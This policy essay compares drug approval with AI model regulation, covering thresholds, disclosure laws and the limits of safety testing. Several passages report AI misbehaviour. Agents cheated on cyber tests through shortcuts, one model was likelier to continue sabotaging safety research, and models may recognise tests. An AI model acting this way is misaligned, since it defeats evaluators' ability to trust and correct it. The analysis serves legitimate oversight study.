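Some customers fine-tune a model, changing its weights by training it further on their own examples. Others leave the weights alone and add scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory or repeated attempts at a task. Either change can make a model more dangerous. Developers also update their own models, and a regulator has to decide which updates create a new product. Carpenter and Ezell add that a new model with nearly the same design and training data as an old one might not need to count as new.

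Suppose government testers examine a model in March. With its safety filters off, it fails to take over a simulated company network in ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. With the filters on, it refuses nearly every request for attack code. The developer releases it. In May a security company, which breaks into its clients' networks with their permission to find weaknesses, starts using the model.

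The developer agrees to turn off the filters, because the security company's staff need attack code for their work. The testers' finding about refusals no longer applies to this customer, but their finding about the model's ability still applies, since they tested that with the filters off.

Next, the security company connects the model to its scanning software and lets it use a billion tokens on each job. This puts the finding about ability in doubt too, because models in UK AISI's tests did better with more tokens. Ten failures at 100 million tokens do not rule out success at a billion.

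Finally, the company fine-tunes the model on records of its past break-ins. The government never examined the resulting weights, and only a new test can show whether the model has become better at attacking.

The March review still holds for the model that the developer released, but the security company is using a modified version. Neither company is in a good position to test that version. Carpenter and Ezell note that companies that deploy models may lack the money, expertise and inside information that developers have. The developer, however, may not know what is in its customer's records, and the regulator may not know that the modified model exists.

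Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would have to publish new test results when it released a model for general access that was materially more capable than its earlier ones, or that had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. This requirement would not apply to the security company's version, because the public can't use it and the developer did not make it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that developers and deployers document planned and foreseeable modifications in the first risk assessment. Testers could then try the likely changes before release. In the example, they would fine-tune the model on records of break-ins and give it a billion tokens in March, so the review would still be useful in May. These extra tests would make the review slower and more expensive, and would still miss changes nobody foresaw. But without them, the government would be reviewing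 a version of the model that many customers don't use.

### Which models need review

President Biden's 2023 order determined which models it covered by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. A developer can estimate this number before training starts. Training on that scale is also hard to hide, because it takes a large data center whose owner can see how much computing a customer uses.

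But compute becomes a worse guide to danger as training methods improve. Suppose developers need only a third as much compute each year as the year before to reach the same abilities. A model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026 (10^26 divided by 9). It would be just as dangerous, but far below the threshold in Biden's order.

California's SB 53 also uses 10^26. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it accepted this threshold as a starting point but warned that it might not cover some powerful models. Anthropic's 2026 framework lowers the threshold to 10^25. That would cover the model in the example, but at the same rate of progress, an equally capable model would fall below the new threshold a few weeks later. The security company's fine-tuning would fall far below both thresholds, because fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the original training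 compute.

A threshold based on measured capability is closer to what governments care about. Trump's order selects models by their cyber abilities, and Anthropic's framework suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a capability threshold. In November, Amodei also preferred capability thresholds to a cap on research compute as a way to slow the field. An agency could hold back a model whose safeguards were too weak for its abilities, which Parekh says would reward developers for making models safer.

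However, officials can't tell whether a model is over a capability threshold until somebody has tested it. They need a test they trust just to decide whether to hold a review, and a developer that wants to avoid review has a reason to test half-heartedly. A government could partly solve this by using training compute to decide which models take a short screening test, and the screening result to decide which get a full review.

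A developer's size is easy to check from company accounts, but it is a poor guide to what its models can do. A small company could build something dangerous and stay exempt if it had an unusually efficient training method or fine-tuned somebody else's model. That is a reason to treat the size limits in Anthropic's framework as a way to share out the cost of regulation, and to look for dangerous models some other way.

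An AI system's intended use is the closest equivalent to a drug's label. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to check high-risk systems against its standards before they deploy them. Review based on intended use suits a product for screening job applicants or reading X-rays, because the seller will say what it is for. It is much less useful against cyberattacks and biological weapons, because attackers will not submit their plans for review.

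### Models inside the company, and models anyone can download

A model can have important consequences before its developer releases it. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to last for decades. VandeHei and Allen report that experts said the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power. But if a model had found a practical attack, a rule covering only releases would have come too late.

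The 1938 drug law had a similar gap, since it kept thalidomide off the market but not out of Merrell's trials. Carpenter and Ezell observe that AI has a further problem, because a thief could copy an unreleased model's weights and run it, while a failed drug can sit on a shelf with little risk that anyone will steal and use it.

Anthropic's June framework would have developers cover internal models in their risk reports if those models were substantially riskier than the ones they offered to customers. Amodei's November plan would require a risk assessment whenever a developer began training a frontier model or using one internally. No finished model exists when training begins, so a regulator would have to judge a forecast of the model's abilities and the developer's plans for securing it.

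A better time for testing would be just after training. Stanton reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it to help with research on more capable ones. A government could run its own tests during a pause like that, though it would have about half the time that Trump's order allows.

Models with downloadable weights have the opposite problem, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic could switch them off for everyone because customers reached them through services it controlled. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards by fine-tuning and run the result in private.

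The Ada Lovelace Institute wants governments to be able to make hosting sites such as Hugging Face withdraw harmful models. That would slow the models' spread but not delete the copies people already had. Researchers are also trying to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning, though Carpenter and Ezell think it is still unclear how much this will help.

A review of a downloadable model should therefore not count safeguards that users can remove. The testers should fine-tune the model as a determined attacker would, and the regulator should assume that it will get only one chance to refuse release. The regulator would also have less reason to examine Sacks's small custom models if businesses built them from downloadable models that had already been through such tests.

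### Can an agency approve a tool that does almost anything?

Chilson's more basic objection is that a company designs and tests a pill for a specific use, while an AI model has endless uses, most of them safe and many of them valuable. If an agency holds a model back because of one danger, it also holds back all the other uses. Chilson adds that models often last only 10 to 15 months, while a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, so a review at the FDA's pace could take longer than the model lasts. Anyone who wants a model "proven safe" also has to explain what safety means and who gets to define it.

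He is right that the FDA's full method does not transfer to AI models. The agency can accept serious side effects in a cancer drug that it would not accept in a headache pill, because it knows what each drug is for. A general-purpose model has no single benefit to weigh against its risks. This is also a problem for Marcus, who wanted a regulator to balance risks and benefits, and for anyone who wants proof that a base model is beneficial.

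Sacks prefers product liability, in which companies pay for the harm their products cause, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Nobody has to define the product in advance, because a court can examine the exact version that caused the harm. The European Union's strict liability rules take effect on December 9, 2026. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and no AI company could pay for a pandemic. Drug makers face both lawsuits and the FDA, so governments can use both liability and review. Amodei also wants developers to remain liable even when they have complied with the rules he proposes, according to Parekh.

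Another answer to Chilson is to review models only for a few specified dangers, rather than for safety in general. Testers can find out whether a model can take over a network without listing everything else it can do. A narrow review can also be faster than one that tries to cover every use. It may be easier to defend against Chilson's claim that an approval process for tools that generate speech would violate the First Amendment, since officials would be judging a model's ability to cause specific harms, not the opinions in its output.

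A short list of dangers has two weaknesses. The same skill can help both attackers and defenders, so an agency can't tell from a high score on a hacking test whether release would do more harm than good. The list may also leave out a danger. Carpenter and Ezell cite the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Anthropic expects that governments will need to revise its list of four dangers.

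The AI Now group preferred to concentrate on applications. An agency can check whether a product reads chest X-rays accurately, because it knows who will use the product, on which patients, and what harm a mistake would do. The group doubted that anyone could identify all of a base model's possible harms in advance, but it wanted developers to document their base models so that reviewers could evaluate the products that use them. But a review of an X-ray product will not reveal that the model underneath can help someone build a weapon.

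The two kinds of review catch different problems, which is a good argument for the Ada Lovelace Institute's two gates. One agency could test the base model for a few severe dangers, and existing regulators could judge its use in medicine, banking and other fields. A model that can't help build a biological weapon might still give terrible medical advice, so the agency would need to describe its decisions carefully enough that hospitals don't mistake a pass for permission to use the model on patients.

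## What disclosed test results tell a regulator when every company tests in its own way

President Biden's 2023 order required AI developers nationwide to disclose test results, and California and New York have since passed disclosure laws. All of them largely let companies choose the tests.

### What Biden's order made companies report

Section 4.2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, applied to companies that were developing, or showed that they intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model," the order's name for the powerful models it covered. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The smallest cluster covered, running at its full theoretical speed, could do enough operations to train a covered model in about 12 days.

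A developer had to report what training it was doing or planning and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model weights and how it kept them secure. Finally, it had to report the results of its red-teaming, which is testing where people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully or reveal dangerous abilities, along with anything it had done to make the model safer.

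Once NIST's guidance existed, the red-team results that companies reported had to follow it. Until then, a company had to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects: helping people outside governments to get biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Because this wording did not require companies to run any tests, a developer that had never tested its model on biological weapons could comply without reporting any results on that subject.

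The legal power came from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony to find out whether American industry can support national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that ran the scheme, therefore had to present AI safety as a question about military supplies. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), it argued that the government needed test results to know whether models were reliable enough to build into military equipment and whether enemies could use them to develop weapons.

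The act also protects the answers as business secrets. The government can publish them only if the president decides that withholding them would harm national defense, so outside researchers could not check what companies reported.

On January 26, 2024, three days before the White House announcement, the bureau sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent system in which a company would tell the bureau every quarter whether it planned to train a model above the threshold in the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to reply to any follow-up. The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies were over the thresholds and that the survey would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year.

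The proposed rule did not prescribe any tests, but it let the bureau choose the "form and manner" of companies' answers. Officials could have required every company to state how many attempts it gave a model, which tools it used and whether the safeguards were on. This would have standardized the reporting without anyone having to agree on a test.

The bureau did not finish the rule while Biden's order was in force. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, the Congressional Research Service notes.

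### How one model can get very different scores

Suppose two developers have identical models that succeed in 5% of attempts at a dangerous task, such as breaking into a certain kind of server. The first developer counts single attempts and reports 5%. The second counts a success if the model gets in at least once in ten independent attempts. The chance that it fails all ten times is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so this developer reports about 40%. Both developers are honest, but an official who sees only the two percentages will think the second model is eight times as dangerous.

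The 40% is the relevant number if an attacker can keep trying until something works, but the 5% is more relevant if the first failure would set off an alarm.

If the second developer mentions that it allowed ten attempts, the official can work backward from 40% to 5%, but only by assuming that every server is equally hard. Suppose instead that the model always gets into five of 100 servers and never into the other 95. Ten attempts are then no better than one, and both developers would report 5%. To tell these cases apart, the official needs the results for each server.

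Tools and safeguards widen the gap between scores further. In the table, better tools raise the model's success rate to 15% per attempt, and the safeguards, when on, block nine out of ten attempts at random.

| Test conditions | Success in a single attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic tools, safeguards off | 5% | 40% |
| Better tools, safeguards off | 15% | 80% |
| Basic tools, safeguards on | 0.5% | 5% |
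| Better tools, safeguards on | 1.5% | 14% |

The same model now has eight honestly reported scores, ranging from 0.5% to 80%. Two of them are 5%, but one is for a single attempt by an unprotected model and the other is for ten attempts by a protected one.

The developers could also choose different tasks. A company that picked well-defended servers would report a lower score than one that picked neglected ones. A developer might also test an early version of the model and then keep training it. If the extra training raised the success rate from 5% to 8% per attempt, the released model would succeed within ten attempts 57% of the time, not the reported 40%.

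Luck also affects the results of small tests. A developer that makes ten attempts with the original model has a 60% chance of seeing no successes. It would need 59 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the true success rate was below 5%.

Something similar happened with a real test in 2025. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, tests whether a model can find what has gone wrong in laboratory procedures. OpenAI gave o3 a version with one right answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, which requires picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that scores on the easier version had reached their ceiling. An official who had only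 OpenAI's figures might have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI was not avoiding an agreed method. The company and the test were the same for both models, but a change in the answer format was enough to hide an improvement.

### What the published reports leave out

Officials could cope with many of these differences if companies described their tests fully. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for describing tests of chemical and biological abilities, which they wrote after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under the checklist, a company can choose any test but should state which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were on, how many times it ran the test, how human experts did on it, and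 what result would have changed its conclusion.

Reed and colleagues then used the checklist to grade three company reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 relevant criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of questions about biological risks. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

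Some of the gaps matter a lot. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues compared its scores with those of human experts and found that the model beat them on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. The virology comparison makes the model look better than it should, because the experts took the harder version of the test. Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no sample question, so readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something.

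No report fully described the elicitation used, meaning the tools, prompts and attempts a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. An official would need that information to tell 5% from 40%.

The grading is limited because all three graders had helped write the checklist, and the companies published their reports before it existed. The grades also measure how well a company described its tests rather than how good the tests were. But Reed and colleagues deliberately picked reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so the average report in 2025 was probably worse.

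### Selective reporting, and what drug regulators do about it

Even a complete account of one test can mislead if the company ran others and did not disclose them. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, there is a 36% chance that it fails every time in a test of 20 attempts. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the run with the fewest successes, the chance that it can truthfully write "no successes in 20 attempts" rises to 89%. If it had to report all 100 attempts, an official would usually see about five successes.

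Researchers use the term "file-drawer problem" for unwelcome results going unreported. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, includes a question about whether companies tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tried several variants of a model to get a high score on general benchmarks. They worry that something similar could happen with tests of dangerous abilities, where a company would want a low score.

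Drug companies have less room for this because they can't easily test in private. The FDA hears about each human trial in advance, and the hospitals and funders involved know about it too. Carpenter and Ezell add that scientists and statisticians routinely help design the trials, register the plans in advance and analyze the results. If a company has registered a plan to follow patients for a year, it will have trouble explaining why it stopped after six months of good results. Reviewers can also search the full reports in an application for problems that a summary would leave out.

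These protections can fail. McCaslin and colleagues point to the painkiller Vioxx, which stayed on sale for five years while its maker, Merck, obscured worrying data about its heart risks.

A government could require AI developers to submit test plans and detailed results without choosing a common test. Before each major test, the developer would file a plan that named the model version, the tasks, the tools, the safeguards and the number of attempts. Officials could object to the plan if, for example, they thought ten attempts were too few. After the test, the developer would hand over a record of every attempt at every task instead of an average.

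With full records from both developers, the official could calculate each model's success rate on single attempts and see that the models behind the 5% and 40% figures were equally capable. But records can't show how a model would have done on tasks it never tried or with tools it never had. If the two developers had used different servers, the official would still need a common test, or a tester who could run the same test on both models.

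Some plans and records would be too dangerous to publish because they describe how to make weapons. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in its own report. A company can also publish a hash of its plan, a short code calculated from the text. If the company later reveals the plan, anyone can recalculate the code to check that the text hasn't changed.

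However, a hash can't prove that the company wrote its plan before it ran the test. A drug trial needs patients and doctors, but an AI developer can run tests overnight on its own computers and then register only the ones that turned out well. A government could make cheating riskier by requiring developers to log all their testing, inspecting those logs and protecting whistleblowers. It would still know less about what happens inside an AI company than the FDA knows about a drug trial.

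Registration also suits fixed tests better than red-teaming, because good red-teamers change their approach as they learn. Requiring them to list everything they tried would make more sense.

### What disclosure can do without a common test

Regulators can use test results for more than comparing companies. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that reporting can make officials aware of new risks, push developers toward safer habits and help governments write better rules. Officials worried by a report could consult experts, ask the developer for more detail or request further tests. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, so they had an interest in how reporting would work, but their main point is sensible, because an official can act on one alarming report without ranking its developer against others.

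Disclosure could also reveal that a company has not tested at all. Voluntary reports do this badly. Reed and colleagues found that some companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little about chemical and biological tests to assess, so readers can't tell whether those companies skipped the tests or withheld the results. A compulsory question would settle this, because the company would have to admit that it had no results or lie to the government. Biden's survey could have produced such admissions, but it is hard to know whether it did because the answers were confidential.

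Disclosing a result also lets people check it later. OpenAI stated in its o3 report that it had used the version of the virology test with one right answer per question. When SecureBio's scores came out, Reed and colleagues could see why they differed from OpenAI's. Without that detail, readers might have blamed an error or dishonesty.

Tracking one developer over time should be easier than comparing two, because a company can keep using the same method. Google's report did this reasonably well, showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat outperformed its predecessors on each test. OpenAI's comparison of o3 with o1 shows that even a consistent method can fail to measure progress once a test becomes too easy. Regulators who want to follow a trend should therefore ask companies to run a harder test alongside the old one for a while before switching.

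The reports also give regulators an easy way to find out which tests exist. All three reports that Reed and colleagues studied included some version of the virology test. An official who wanted to create a common standard would learn that the industry already had a candidate, and that the first things to settle were which questions to include and whether a model should pick one answer or several. Officials can learn this without penalties or inspections, but they have to understand what they are reading. Kolt and colleagues warn that governments will need time to build this expertise.

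The threat of a penalty for lying is harder to assess, but it works best when a company makes a specific claim. A company could truthfully say "we tested the model for cyber risks" after running almost any test. If it falsely reported "no successes in 100 attempts with the safeguards off," an investigator with access to the logs could disprove it. So a regulator that wants honest reports should require details, even if it does not care which test a company uses.

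### California and New York let developers write their own rules

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main American experiment with compulsory disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a yearly framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially changed model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody could soon die or be badly hurt. The state attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company.

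The legislature knew that companies' reports were inconsistent. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules, reproduces the law's finding that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers is required." But under the law, each developer writes its own framework and must then follow it. If one developer committed to counting single attempts and another to counting sets of ten, both could comply fully while reporting 5% and 40% for the same model.

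These frameworks can be vague about which results a company will publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 64% for its promises to disclose test results, which included publishing "a summary of evaluation results." The company could keep that promise by publishing any of the eight numbers in the table above. This kind of law also gives companies a reason to be vague, because precise promises are easier to break.

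SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by requiring safety testing and annual outside audits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, early drafts of SB 53 also let the attorney general write rules on the law's key definitions, but the legislature removed that power and instead asked the state's technology department for recommendations. Late changes also removed risk assessments of models that companies use only internally from the public requirements. The state receives confidential summaries of these assessments, according to a 2025 California Assembly committee analysis.

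Supporters think it makes sense to start this way. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence that can guide later policy. New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends this approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The o3 case gives this argument some support, since a law passed in early 2025 could easily have required the version of the virology test that had stopped working.

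Critics reply that the state can't tell whether companies are keeping their promises. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intent" when catastrophic risks call for verified compliance. The fines may not deter the biggest companies either, since a developer that earns $10 billion a year takes in enough to cover a $1 million fine in less than an hour.

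The criticism about verification is stronger than the one about missing standards. A common test would help California compare developers, but a company could lie about its score just as easily as it could on its own test. Inspectors with access to the records could catch such lies with either kind of test.

In the law's first year, its reporting requirements did not cover a hack involving OpenAI's AI, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 1047 and SB 53, called the narrower scope a mistake. Incident reports matter more when test results are hard to interpret, because they can show that a model did something its developer's tests had not predicted.

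In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published a study of how to put SB 53 into practice. In it, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law's approach as "trust but verify," in which companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and government checks their claims. They think California has taken a critical first step but has not finished the verification part. The state needs more people and organizations that can evaluate models. It also has to make sure it learns enough about serious incidents and decide how detailed the frameworks should be. If officials asked companies to state the number of attempts, the tools and the safeguards in every framework, they could close much of the gap between 5% and 40% without writing any tests.

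The study is mainly a guide for officials and contains no assessment of what each company disclosed, so it can't show whether the first year of reports made anyone safer. Its writers also have ties to the subject. Singer and Phillips-Robins both worked on it, one contributor has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

California has slowly started to build a system of independent checks. One new law, SB 813, creates a class of state-approved auditors, and another, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to hire an auditor, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Developers have some reason to volunteer, because an audit under SB 813 could count in their favor if they were later sued. In September 2026, Governor Newsom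 ordered state agencies to speed up this work and to recommend, by mid-November, whether independent checks should be compulsory and whether auditors should work inside the companies.

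## What safety tests can measure, in early 2024 and now

A government needs better tests to offer if it wants companies to stop choosing their own. The US government had none in January 2024, when its reporting rule took effect, and researchers still disagreed about what the existing tests meant. Testers have since become good at measuring some abilities, especially hacking. They have also found that some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

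### Testing in early 2024

President Biden's order mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system." The definition left open which flaws to look for, who should look for them and what to do about them. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues compared six publicly known exercises, including OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and a mass event at the DEF CON hacker conference.

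The exercises shared a name but differed widely in what they looked for and how long they took. Some teams looked for specific dangers to national security, and others for anything "harmful." Two exercises lasted six or seven months, while crowdworkers in others spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Testers short of time tended to return to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, so if an exercise found no harm of a more difficult kind, that might only mean nobody had tried to produce it.

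All six exercises found harmful behavior, but none led to a decision to hold a model back. Feffer and colleagues suggest this is because employees may never recommend blocking their employer's product, and outsiders who would recommend it usually can't make it happen. Only three of the six teams published examples of what they found, though one of those three released all 38,961 of its attacks.

The research literature was just as mixed. Of the 104 papers Feffer and colleagues collected, 69 dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech. Even bomb-making instructions fell into this group, because anyone can find similar information on Wikipedia. Only 19 papers dealt solely with harms that nearly everyone would call unacceptable, such as leaking private data. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk came close to "security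 theater." They still saw some value in it, because in every case it had exposed problems that more systematic methods seemed to miss.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, also had problems. Anthropic wrote in October 2023 that trivial formatting changes, such as putting the answer choices in square brackets instead of round ones, could change a model's accuracy on a popular benchmark by about 5%. A week before the White House announcement, the testing group Apollo Research warned in *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) that laws might soon tie limits on risk to particular tests, and it asked for more rigorous methods first. It also told NIST that the field had few widely recognized definitions of "evaluation," "red-teaming" or "benchmarking."

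In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that outside testers should be able to examine a model's weights, fine-tune it to bring out dormant abilities, and read the developer's own test records. As far as the public knew, outside testers of the leading models had worked mainly with black-box access, meaning they could ask a model questions and read its answers but could not look inside. Such testers can't study a model separately from the filters around it, so they may not know whether a safe answer came from the model or a filter. A developer that knows the questions in advance can also fix the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

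*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for a useful audit, partly because the results show how the system would behave in practice. That argument is reasonable, but it is weaker for a model that behaves differently when a question looks like a test.

Some testers had already moved from questions to tasks. Beth Barnes's team, which had tested GPT-4, became an independent organization called METR in late 2023. It gave 12 tasks to four simple AI agents, models with tools that let them act on their own, and the agents could finish only the easiest. By early February 2024, AISI, the British institute, had begun testing models before release. That May it published its first technical results, which covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent abilities and how well safeguards worked.

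Testers in early 2024 therefore had plenty to measure but no agreement on what mattered most. Each team set its own methods and time limits, no rule specified what it had to report, and nobody had said what result should stop a release. Feffer and colleagues drew up questions for future red teams, including how much risk they would accept and whether anyone else could repeat the exercise.

These problems persisted into 2025. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's testers, found "many open questions" about how to run red-teaming. Six months later, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argued that testers focused too narrowly on technical flaws in models.

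### What 3,000 patients can prove

Drug trials show what a regulator can learn from a mature test. If 3,000 patients take a new drug and none has a serious reaction, the regulator can estimate an upper limit on how common such reactions are, though it cannot rule them out.

If the true rate were one in 1,000, each patient would have a 99.9% chance of being fine. The chance that all 3,000 would be fine is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean trial even less likely. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of patients. The same rule gives an upper limit of about 5% for the 59 failed attacks in the previous section.

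A drug can stay within that limit and still harm many people. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has a 26% chance of appearing at least once in a trial of 3,000, yet it would hurt about 100 people if a million took the drug. But the regulator knows how much the trial could have missed, and can ask for a bigger one.

Suppose an AI model answers 3,000 questions about dangerous subjects and gives no harmful answers. Future users won't pick their questions at random from the same pool as the testers, so this result doesn't show that the model's failure rate in use will be below 0.1%.

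Random testing can miss weaknesses that attackers would find by searching for them. If only one question in a million gets around a model's safeguards, a random test of 3,000 questions has a 99.7% chance of missing them all. An attacker can let a program search until it finds one, then reuse it and post it online. The safeguards could then fail nearly every time someone copies it. In February 2026, AISI announced that it had built an automated method that finds "universal jailbreaks," prompts that get around safeguards on many different requests, even in the best-defended systems. Drug testing differs because patients do not search for ways to make a pill hurt them.

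The 3,000 answers may also contain less information than they seem to. If the testers reworded each of 30 questions 100 times, and the model treats all versions of a question alike, they have only 30 independent results. The limit is then three divided by 30, or 10%, which is a hundred times weaker than it looked.

Real use may also differ from the test. A model that gives harmless answers in a chat window may cause harm when a company connects it to email, a web browser and customers' files. A drug's effects can also change outside a trial, such as when patients take it with other medicines, but doctors have a fair idea which combinations are risky, and the drug stays the same.

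Finally, the rule of three covers only the harms that testers count. Drug trials define "serious reaction", and doctors examine the patients. But a tester who has never seen an AI model cause a particular kind of disaster may not know which of the 3,000 answers would have contributed to one.

### Harms that nobody has counted

Carpenter and Ezell consider this one of the main differences between the two fields. Drug regulators usually know where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so toxicologists have spent decades working out how to detect liver damage, how likely it is and what happens to patients who suffer it. Cancer medicine has a specialty that studies what its drugs do to the heart. Drug trials are also large enough for standard statistical methods to work.

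A regulator may be able to name a harm from AI but not say how likely it is. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. A cyberattack in which an AI model shuts down a country's hospitals is easy to imagine, but there is no record of past cases from which to calculate a rate. Carpenter and Ezell think AI also involves a deeper uncertainty, about harms nobody has thought of yet. Red-teaming does little to find these, because testers mostly try what they can imagine. People also tend to assume that nothing worse can happen than what already has.

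A regulator need not ban a model just because it can imagine the model causing harm. Carpenter and Ezell warn against letting the most horrific scenario decide the policy, and say that any exercise in imagining harms should also consider how people would respond to the danger.

Drug testing differs from AI testing partly because it is older. Testing for birth defects was not standard when Merrell applied to sell thalidomide. Drug regulators have a long list of known dangers today because drugs have hurt many people. AI testers can add to their list as incidents happen, but some of the harms they worry about would be too severe to learn about this way.

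### Hacking, biology and agents in 2026

Testers have made the most progress on hacking, where success is easy to check, for example by whether an agent takes over a simulated network. AISI can now measure trends as well as individual models. It estimates that the length of the hacking tasks models can finish has been doubling every few months, and that the pace has increased. It also found that recent models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

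These measurements depend heavily on how testers elicit a model's abilities. Models score higher when testers raise the cap on computing, as happened on The Last Ones, and AISI found that the cap also changes how fast the field appears to be progressing. Two agencies using different caps could test the same models and disagree about whether progress was speeding up.

A high score can mislead too. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of cyber ability. An agent that reaches the answer by a shortcut the testers left open by accident may get credit for a break-in it can't do. To catch this, someone has to read the records of what the agent did, and a long run produces a lot to read.

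In biology, the hard part is working out how much danger a test score indicates. The virology test in the previous section shows that models can compete with experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, but a novice advised by such a model may still fail at the lab work. The most direct way to find out is a study like a drug trial, in which some people get the model and others don't.

OpenAI published an early safety test in January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students for tasks related to creating a biological threat. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the accuracy of the answers out of 10. The biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants only wrote answers,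 so the experiment could not show whether anyone would have succeeded in a laboratory.

In a laboratory study in the summer of 2025, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone for a series of tasks that resembled the steps of constructing a virus. Only 5.2% of the people with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core tasks, though the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their chances of success.

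That is a much better test than a list of questions, but with 153 people it was still too small to settle the question. A drug company could run a larger trial of the same drug. If an AI regulator ran a larger trial, it would get a more precise answer, but about models that people had already stopped using.

Testers also check whether agents might act against the people in charge of them. In one set of tests, the UK's AISI gives a model AI safety research to do and checks whether it sabotages the work. AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Anthropic's Opus 4.7 started any sabotage on its own. But Mythos Preview was about twice as likely as the earlier Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage that was already under way. AISI could not rule out that the models behaved well because they detected that they were being tested.

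### Models that recognize a test

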